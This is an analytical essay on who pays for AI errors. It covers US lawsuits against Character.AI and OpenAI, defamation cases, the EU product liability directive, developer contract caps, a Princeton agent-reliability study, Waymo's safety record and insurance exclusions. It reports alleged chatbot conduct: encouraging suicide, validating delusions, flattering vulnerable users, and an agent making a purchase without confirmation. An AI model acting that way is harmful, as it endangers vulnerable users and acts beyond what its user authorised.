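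In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to continue. At this stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she decided that Garcia would have a valid claim if she could prove them. The judge did not rule on whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the chatbots' messages. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, even when somebody blames a game or a film for a killing. Garcia could still bring product claims over the app's failure to check ages, its lack of a way to report problems, its human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content.

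The distinction matters for ordinary errors because a missing age check is a feature of an app, but a wrong answer about a drug is information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. Developers will want courts to treat a chatbot's false answer as information, like the encyclopedia's contents, while their opponents will say it is a defective product.

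Some of Garcia's other claims didn't depend on whether the app was a product. Conway found that the company owed users a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She also let Garcia argue negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness, based on a Florida law against simulating sexual acts online for children under 16. That claim requires neither design test, because the statute sets the standard.

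Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned of the dangers of the technology behind Character A.I. and that Google had supplied specialized computing without which the app would not exist. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable for aiding and abetting the harm. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

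The parties settled before any court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Conway's order is therefore one trial judge's reasoning, which other courts may follow or ignore. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes the order as a sign that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to AI. Law professor Eric Goldman is more skeptical in his blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggesting that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

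Lawsuits can change a company's conduct before anyone wins one. In late 2025, while facing a lawsuit, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and newspapers were also pressing the company, so the suit may not have been the only cause. The company kept children away from a product that could harm them, which is often cheaper than making the product safe for them, and the change had little to do with accuracy.

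### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents claim that the chatbot encouraged him to take his life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports OpenAI's argument that, to the extent anything "caused" the death, Adam's misuse or unintended use of ChatGPT contributed to it. A month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls.

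In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court combined *Raine* with 11 other California suits (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order did not address whether ChatGPT was defective, and it paused most arguments over whether the complaints were legally sound until a judge took over the combined cases.

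In the petition behind the order, the plaintiffs' lawyers say that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make people dependent. They point to its memory for intimate details, imitation of human empathy, tendency to agree with users and prolong conversations, and constant availability. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight suits discussed in the petition concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of those five alleged that OpenAI violated California's law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide.

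Three more suits have followed. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot caused them to develop psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). The organization behind the three suits expects them to join the combined proceeding. In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed delusions that led him to kill his mother and himself. A judge let that case continue in April 2026, deciding only that it could run alongside a state suit over the mother's death (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

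These cases don't fit well with the idea that liability will make AI more accurate. The plaintiffs mostly object to how ChatGPT treated vulnerable people. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the combined suits were not about made-up facts or bad business advice. A developer could halve its model's factual errors and still have a model that flatters a delusional user, and fixing the flattery would not necessarily reduce the errors.

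A few newer suits concern something closer to ordinary error. Wan's parents, for example, blame the content of medical advice. A Florida pastor has also sued OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If courts allow claims like these, developers will have a financial reason to reduce medical errors, which can injure people. That reason would not extend to an error that only costs someone money.

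### Defamation and legal advice

People can sue over a chatbot's false statements about them under defamation law, which has its own rules on fault and harm. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it.

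Judge Tracie Cason rejected the claim for several reasons. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist had seen signs that this answer was unreliable, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters had also not shown that OpenAI was careless or that the story had harmed him. He had argued that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up statements about people. Cason answered that this standard would make OpenAI liable for operating a product capable of mistakes, whatever it had done to reduce them. Her reasoning resembles the design tests in that a developer that takes reasonable steps against errors does not owe damages for the ones that remain.

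*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is a harder case for the developer. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. It says customers canceled contracts because they believed what they saw at the top of a search page, and it claims more than $100 million in losses. If it can prove this, Google cannot rely on the facts that protected OpenAI in Walters's case, where the story's only reader was a skeptical journalist and Walters could show no damage.

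Other defamation claims end without a ruling. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false statements that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, so the case set no precedent on what Meta owed him.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026, Nippon's American insurance company alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a disability benefits dispute she had settled with the company. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped her write many meritless court papers, which the insurer had to pay lawyers to answer. The insurer accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, interfering with the settlement and abusing the courts. These are not product defect claims, but if they succeeded, OpenAI would have to pay part of the cost that self-represented litigants using chatbots impose on their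 opponents. Sanctions against lawyers don't address that cost because these litigants have no lawyers.

### Other obstacles to payment

OpenAI continues to deny that ChatGPT is a product. In the combined California cases, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and the product claims would fail if the court accepted that label. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company has also told a Florida court, in suits over a mass shooting, that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product.

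California's social media litigation gives OpenAI some support. In October 2023, a state judge held that social media platforms are not products and dismissed the product claims against their owners. But she let a negligence claim go ahead, according to *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024), a later ruling in the same proceeding. A jury has since found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded her millions of dollars. OpenAI could therefore win the argument over the word "product" and still face a jury, which would decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. That standard, too, is less demanding than near-zero error.

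Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, such as a user's post. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so the protection fits it poorly, although a developer might argue that the model only reworks what other people wrote. Plaintiffs also try to avoid the statute by attacking design features, an approach that won a verdict against Meta and YouTube. In June 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn that verdict because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content", as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes her. Meta expects to win on appeal.

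Free speech is a more serious defense for AI developers. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protects, but didn't explain why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a choice made by a language model is a human being's expression.

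FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory and says courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. If a higher court agreed, claims over the content of answers, including false ones, would be harder to win than claims over age checks or missing parental controls.

A plaintiff who proves a defect must also prove that it caused the harm. Suicide has many causes, and developers can point to a user's earlier illness, family circumstances or attempts to get around safeguards. In Wan's case, the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* notes that the medical findings, which include a low level of the drug in her blood, do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. Her family has unusually detailed evidence from chat records, in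 which she reported a seizure and the chatbot allegedly encouraged her to keep lowering the dose. Claims about warnings can also fail because, as Conway explained, under Florida law somebody who did not read a product's warning cannot blame their injury on its wording.

American courts usually don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, which is an obstacle for businesses. The US Supreme Court applied this economic loss rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which defective turbines had damaged only themselves and cost the ships' operators repairs and lost income. A buyer who gets a disappointing product has to rely on its contract with the seller. Some courts also require a physical injury when people claim for more than financial loss. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal court dismissed claims over gambling addiction because New York law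 required a physical injury. That requirement could also be a problem for people who say that a chatbot damaged only their mental health.

The economic loss rule excludes from product liability most of the losses that are supposed to make businesses pay for accuracy. The hypothetical law firm that loses $20,000 on a fabricated citation has suffered no injury or property damage, so to recover the money it would have to show that the developer broke a promise in their contract. Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot misled about a fare, and product law gave the airline no obvious way to recover that loss from whoever built the chatbot.

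### The European directive

The European Union has settled some of these disputes with Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. Because a directive binds governments, people in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive against a private developer until the national law is in force.

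The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a remote server, and treats an AI developer as the manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble also excludes information as such, including the content of media files and e-books. European courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a fault in the software or just bad information.

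A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but the word "entitled" lets judges require more safety than users actually expect. Judges can be very demanding when a failure could kill. In 2015, the EU's highest court held that every pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a batch with an abnormal risk of failure could count as defective, even if nobody had shown a fault in that particular device. A court could apply the same reasoning to a medical AI system with a known tendency to make dangerous errors. However, the existence of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective, which weakens the pressure to match the best model on sale.

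The directive helps injured people most with evidence. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the person suing may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions.

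Developers keep a state-of-the-art defense, which means they are not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The defense could excuse a new kind of failure, but it would rarely excuse an invented fact or a model's excessive agreement with its users, because researchers have described both problems for years. The relevant time includes the period when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating a model may have to respond to what researchers learn after its release. Countries can remove the defense for particular kinds of product.

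The kinds of loss that the directive covers leave out most of what a business would want to recover:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Yes |
| Loss or corruption of data used for work | No |
| Fines, lost clients or lost profits with no other damage | No |

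Only individuals can claim, although a company such as an insurer can take over an individual's claim. A European family in the Raines' position would have an easier case than under the old rules, especially because recognized psychological harm counts as injury. The new rules would not help a European law firm that filed a fabricated citation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive to ease claims based on fault, which could have covered more kinds of loss, but it abandoned the plan in 2025.

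### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal product liability statute for AI. The main proposal to create one is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, which would end the argument about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. It would also let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect, so the bill would not make developers pay for every harmful error.

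Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would move in the other direction. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a lawyer or doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about how its model works and where it fails, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Professionals would bear more of the loss, so they would have more reason to pay for accuracy, and the documentation might help them find it. But the developer would no longer have to fear a suit from the professionals' clients.

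Congress could also affect these cases by limiting state law, which supplies most of the rules on product liability. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Goldman's blog noted that its effect on lawsuits like Garcia's would depend on the final wording. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The Durbin–Hawley and Lummis bills have not become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

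## Who bears the cost of AI errors, and what do they buy to avoid it?

Product liability law leaves most purely financial losses to contracts, and several contracts can separate an AI developer from the person harmed by a wrong answer. A developer sells access to a model to a software company (the application vendor), which uses it to build a product such as a customer-service chatbot. A deployer, such as an airline, puts the chatbot on its website, and a passenger relies on its answer. If the answer is wrong, the passenger loses money first. Whether anyone else pays depends on whom the passenger can sue and what the companies have promised each other.

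### The airline paid in *Moffatt*

The best-known case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied within a week, and spent months trying to get part of the money back.

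Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Of this, C$650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and tribunal fees.

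Reasonable care is a negligence standard, but Rivers did not discuss how often the chatbot made mistakes or what it would have cost to prevent them. Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. A deployer that cannot show how it tested its chatbot may therefore face something close to strict liability, paying for every wrong answer that someone reasonably relied on. But the decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly: it tried to rely on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal.

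No developer or vendor took part in the case, and Rivers ordered only the airline to pay. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since Moffatt consulted it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Correcting one known answer is much cheaper than buying a more accurate system.

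Claims as small as Moffatt's give a deployer little reason to buy one. If one answer in 1,000 misled a customer, and every misled customer claimed and won C$812, the airline's expected loss would be 81 cents per answer. If only one in 50 of those customers pursued a claim as persistently as Moffatt did, it would be less than two cents.

### How contracts keep the cost away from developers

An airline in Air Canada's position could try to recover the money from its vendor, and the vendor from the developer. But developers' standard terms leave little to recover. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company supplies its models "as is" and does not promise that their outputs are accurate. It accepts no liability for lost profits, revenue or goodwill, and limits other damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits also apply to claims for negligence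 and strict product liability. Customers must judge when a person should review the outputs, and must warn their own users to check factual statements before relying on them.

Some vendors pass the warning on to their customers. *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, from Law Insider's online library of contract language, lists three software agreements in which the vendor's customers acknowledge that outputs may be false and need independent checking. An airline that had signed one of these agreements would find it hard to blame the vendor for an invented fare rule. The airline could also show the warning to its passengers. Rivers did not mention any warning on Air Canada's chatbot, and a clear one might have changed the result. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. If a warning had protected Air Canada, the passenger would have borne the loss, and the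 chatbot would still have been as inaccurate as before.

The disclaimer is the main obstacle to recovering a loss the size of Moffatt's, because most vendors pay a developer far more than C$812 a year, so the loss would fall under the cap. The cap matters for larger losses. Suppose our hypothetical law firm pays $6,000 a year for a model and loses $20,000 over a fabricated citation. Even if it proved that the developer had broken the contract, it could recover at most $6,000, and nothing for the clients it lost.

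OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 had a similar cap and made customers "solely responsible" for how they used outputs and for judging their accuracy. OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. But customers had to indemnify OpenAI (cover its legal costs and any damages) when somebody sued over an application that the customer had built, and the cap did not apply to that duty. If a passenger had sued OpenAI directly over an airline's chatbot, the vendor could have owed OpenAI an unlimited amount. A new version of the agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. The site's machine-written summary gives the same 12-month limit.

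AI agents, which take actions such as sending messages or buying things, can make mistakes that take effect before anyone checks them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for supervising its agents and for whatever the agents do or buy on their behalf. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without getting the user's confirmation. Under the current terms, a user would have to take up an error like that with their bank or payment provider.

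These contracts bind only the people who accept them. Outsiders such as Wolf River Electric, the solar company suing Google over its search summaries, never agreed to any cap. Large customers can also negotiate better terms than developers' standard ones. For most deployers, however, the contracts come close to the basic version of Tsoy's model, in which the developer pays no damages and gains from accuracy only if customers will pay more for it.

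Developers do accept liability for one kind of loss. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all promise to protect business customers who are sued because an AI output infringed somebody's intellectual property, such as a copyright. Anthropic's 12-month cap doesn't apply to this promise. Microsoft requires customers to use its content filters, and OpenAI won't pay if the customer disabled or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features.

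A developer could make the same kind of promise about accuracy. It might agree to compensate a customer for fabricated citations if the customer had run every brief through a citation checker, which would give the developer a direct reason to reduce errors. One obstacle is moral hazard, since a law firm with such a guarantee would have less reason to read the cases itself. The developer also cannot predict what a wrong answer will cost, because the same invented case might embarrass one firm and lose another a major client. Too few customers may have asked for a guarantee to make it worth offering.

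### A better model or a $30 check

A deployer that bears the cost of errors can pay for a more accurate model, but other options compete for the same money. It can pay a person or buy software to check the outputs. It can use AI only for tasks where mistakes are cheap, or not use it at all. It can also insure against the loss. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

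The law firm example shows how much this competition matters. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lowered the firm's expected loss from $200 to $20 a brief, so the better model was worth $180 a brief if the firm had no other protection. But suppose a clerk can look up the citations for $30 a brief and catch 95% of the fabrications. With the old model, that leaves $10 of expected loss, for a total cost of $40. With the better model, it leaves $1, for a total of $31.

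| Cost per brief | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate | Value of the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| $30 check | $40 | $31 | $9 |
| Cheaper of the two | $40 | $20 | $20 |

A firm that is free to choose would check the old model's work but use the better model's work unchecked. Switching models would cut its cost from $40 to $20 a brief, so the better model is worth at most $20 a brief. If the court requires the check anyway, as under the rule in *Whiting*, the cost falls only to $31 and the better model is worth $9.

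The same reasoning works for any error rate *e*, loss *L*, checking cost *c* and share of errors caught *q*. The firm expects to pay *eL* without a check and *c* + (1 − *q*)*eL* with one. The check pays off when *qeL* is greater than *c*, which in this example means an error rate above about 0.16%. If the check is compulsory, any improvement in accuracy is worth only 1 − *q* times what it would be worth without the check, or 5% as much if the check catches 95% of errors.

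A compulsory check greatly reduces what a developer could earn from accuracy. For a model used on a million briefs a year, cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would be worth $900,000 with the check, compared with $18 million without it. Both figures would be lower if the loss were less than $20,000. At Vaquill AI's median payment of $3,000, the first tenfold cut would be worth $1.35 a brief to a firm that had to check anyway.

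Cheaper checking has a similar effect. If software could do the clerk's job equally well for $3, the firm would pay $13 a brief with the old model and $4 with the better one. It would use the checker with both models even if no court required it, so the better model would be worth $9 a brief either way. Some AI progress could therefore reduce the demand for accurate models by making their mistakes easier to catch.

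A better model can increase the number of errors that reach a judge if it leads a firm to stop checking citations. If a firm files 1,000 briefs a year, its old model might fabricate ten citations, of which a clerk misses about one every two years. The better model fabricates only one a year, but without a clerk to check for it, that one reaches the court. The firm saves money, but judges and opponents see twice as many fabrications.

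Accuracy can be worth more when it makes a new use of AI profitable. Suppose AI would save the firm only $30 of staff time on a minor filing that carries the same risk of a $20,000 loss. With the old model, the cheapest safe way to use AI costs $40, so the firm does better without it. With the better model, expected losses are $20, so the firm gains $10. If many tasks are like this one, developers could earn a lot by reducing errors, because deployers would save money on work they now refuse to give to AI.

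The demand for accuracy should be greatest where checking is impractical. An airline can't have a clerk read every chatbot answer before a passenger sees it. Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar distinction between tools that assist a person and systems that act alone. They argue that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the code. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

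### What buyers say and what they spend

Surveys show that businesses worry about AI errors, but the available ones don't measure how much businesses would pay for accuracy. Besides the survey in which 60% of business leaders admitted slowing their AI projects, Trout and colleagues cite one in which more than 90% wanted insurance designed for the risks of advanced AI. That result suits the insurer that employs the paper's lead author. Respondents can also easily say they want a product when nobody has quoted them a premium. And wanting insurance doesn't imply wanting a better model, since a business might want the policy so that it can keep using the model it has.

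Ordinary users have similar worries. Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, Rabanser and colleagues report. The category included both mistakes and the work of verifying answers. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has some commercial reason to act on the result. But users who complain about unreliability may still refuse to pay extra for a more reliable model.

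Errors do not seem to have held businesses back much. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Businesses may have delayed their riskiest projects while spending heavily on others. That would fit the calculation above, in which a deployer avoids errors by choosing its tasks and checking the work. In another survey they cite, only one in five businesses had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents, so many deployers may not have worked out what their errors cost.

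Prices would be better evidence than surveys, but they are hard to interpret. Developers usually charge more for their larger models, which tend to be more accurate but can also do harder work. A law firm that pays for the expensive model may want fewer invented cases or better arguments. Market shares are also hard to interpret, because a model may be popular for its speed, its price or the software that comes with it. A clean test of demand for reliability would need two models with equal ability but different error rates, sold to customers who knew the difference.

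Competition may also be weak. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments. With so few suppliers, a developer can charge customers for more of an improvement's value, which gives it more reason to invest. But a customer unhappy with the error rate has few alternatives and little power to demand a contract that makes the developer pay for mistakes.

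### Have agents become more reliable?

If businesses were paying developers to make agents more dependable, tests should show the improvement. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with requests for refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

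The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used the results to calculate 12 measures intended to separate reliability from accuracy, their term for the average success rate.

Outcome consistency, for example, measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for the task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 if all five of its attempts succeed or all five fail, but only 0.04 if three succeed. Consistency matters to a deployer that wants to use AI more narrowly. If an agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, the deployer can give those tasks to a person, but if it fails at a random tenth, any task left to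 it could fail.

Overall reliability improved only slightly, although accuracy rose steadily. There was a moderate gain on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The average hides large differences between the measures:

| Measure | What it tests | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result on repeated attempts | Still low, with little improvement |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | Clear improvement |
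| Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on airline tasks, no better on GAIA |
| Prompt robustness | Same success rate when instructions are reworded | Modest improvement, large differences between models |
| Fault robustness | Recovery when a tool fails | Already high in most models |
| Compliance | Keeping to rules on refunds, identity checks and so on | Far fewer violations |

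Discrimination would help our law firm. Suppose the old model could flag a tenth of its briefs as doubtful, and these contained nine out of every ten fabrications. If the clerk checked only the flagged briefs, checking would cost $3 per brief, averaged across all briefs, and leave an expected loss of $29. The total of $32 is less than the $40 the firm pays to have every brief checked. But on open-ended tasks like those in GAIA, today's models are not getting better at giving this kind of warning.

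Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. A deployer that pays for a larger model may therefore get more successes but no more predictable results.

These results don't show that errors are as common as they were two years ago, because higher accuracy means fewer failures, and errors in ordinary use cost our law firm money. The two test sets cover a small part of what agents do, and the researchers ran each with a single set of supporting software. They also used an AI model, GPT-4o, to judge rule violations. Their overall score averages quite different qualities, and a deployer that doesn't care whether an agent takes the same steps each time could reasonably calculate it differently.

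Progress was uneven, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and compliance, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their methods secret. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on the airline tasks, even though these errors cost a deployer money most directly. Buyers may not be demanding consistency, or developers may not yet know how to provide it, and the test results aren't enough to determine which.

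### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence that a company will make an AI system much more reliable when it has to pay for the accidents. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both develops the driving software and runs the taxis, so it can't shift the cost of a crash to a deployer by contract. The taxis have no driver to catch mistakes, and a passenger in the back seat couldn't act on a warning to check the driving.

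Waymo (2024) compared its record with data from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. The study used liability claims, in which someone blames a driver for injury or property damage, as a stand-in for crashes the driver caused. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars had covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human Progress, a website about long-term improvements in living conditions, quotes Waymo's counts.

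| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo also did better than people driving newer cars with driver-assistance features. Claims are a useful measure because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and because insurers investigate them before paying. But a claim doesn't prove fault, and both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results. Two is also a small number. If bad luck had made it seven, the reduction would have been a smaller but still large 73%. Waymo has an interest in the result, and Swiss Re may hope to insure such cars. The study dates from December 2024, so it describes an older version of the software and a much smaller fleet than today's.

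Liability alone probably does not explain this record. Waymo had about 69 fewer property claims and 24 fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. If property claims average $10,000 and injury claims $100,000, that saved about $3.1 million, or 12 cents a mile. Investors put $5.6 billion into Waymo in October 2024 alone. At a billion miles a year, the saving would be about $120 million, and a single terrible crash could cost far more than the average. Even so, avoided damages look small beside what Waymo has spent, and its investors are mainly betting on a taxi service that doesn't have to pay drivers.

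That business depends on permission to operate. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission before a company can carry paying passengers without a driver, and federal regulators have required crash reports since 2021. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Waymo's competitor Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country. The following year its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxi business, which it would not have done over damages for one injured person alone.

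Arizona regulates driverless cars much more lightly than California, but comparing Waymo's claim rates in Phoenix and San Francisco would be a poor way to measure the effect of regulation. Waymo develops its software for both cities, so a safeguard it adds to satisfy California also protects people in Phoenix. Waymo's record shows that very low error rates are possible when one company makes the system, runs it and could lose its whole business over a serious failure. A developer whose model invents a court case or a fare rule faces no comparable risk, since law firms and airlines need no permit to use a chatbot.

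## Which AI losses will insurers cover?

Many businesses can't operate without insurance, even where the law doesn't require it, because customers often won't hire a supplier that can't prove it has cover. CSIS argues that for many companies, an activity nobody will insure is effectively prohibited. Insurers could therefore press deployers to take care where courts and contracts do not, provided they are willing to cover AI losses.

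### Cover under policies that never mention AI

Most insurance for AI losses comes from policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. These policies cover broad kinds of loss, such as bodily injury or a professional's mistake, and an AI error can cause such a loss as easily as a human error can. The insurance broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times, which doesn't explain how Aon measured it. The figure leaves out uninsured risk, so it doesn't show how much AI risk insurers have excluded. As recently as September 2026, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard.

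Silent coverage can be broad. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, suggests that general liability insurance may pay for an accident with a self-driving vehicle, and employment practices insurance for discrimination by an AI hiring tool. But an error can fall outside every policy. In a hypothetical case from National Law Review, an AI tool writes up a medical consultation and invents a critical detail. The doctor misses it, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note, this is ordinary malpractice, and the professional liability insurer should pay. If the software put the invented detail straight into a prescription order, the insurer might argue that no professional made a mistake. The doctor's general liability policy excludes professional services, and cyber policies mainly cover data breaches and other security failures. The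 company that sold the tool may have insurance, but its contract with the doctor may cap what it owes.

Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks, which caused losses under policies written without hackers in mind. In July 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's of London required every policy to either exclude cyber losses or explicitly cover them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that American regulators set a similar disclosure standard for AI.

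An insurer that never asks about AI charges careful and careless users the same premium. Silent coverage therefore gives clients little reason to pay for a more accurate model until their claims records start to affect their premiums.

### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language for American insurers. In July 2025 it published three optional exclusions for generative AI, which took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures somebody, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel.

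| Form | Losses removed if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products already sold or work already finished |

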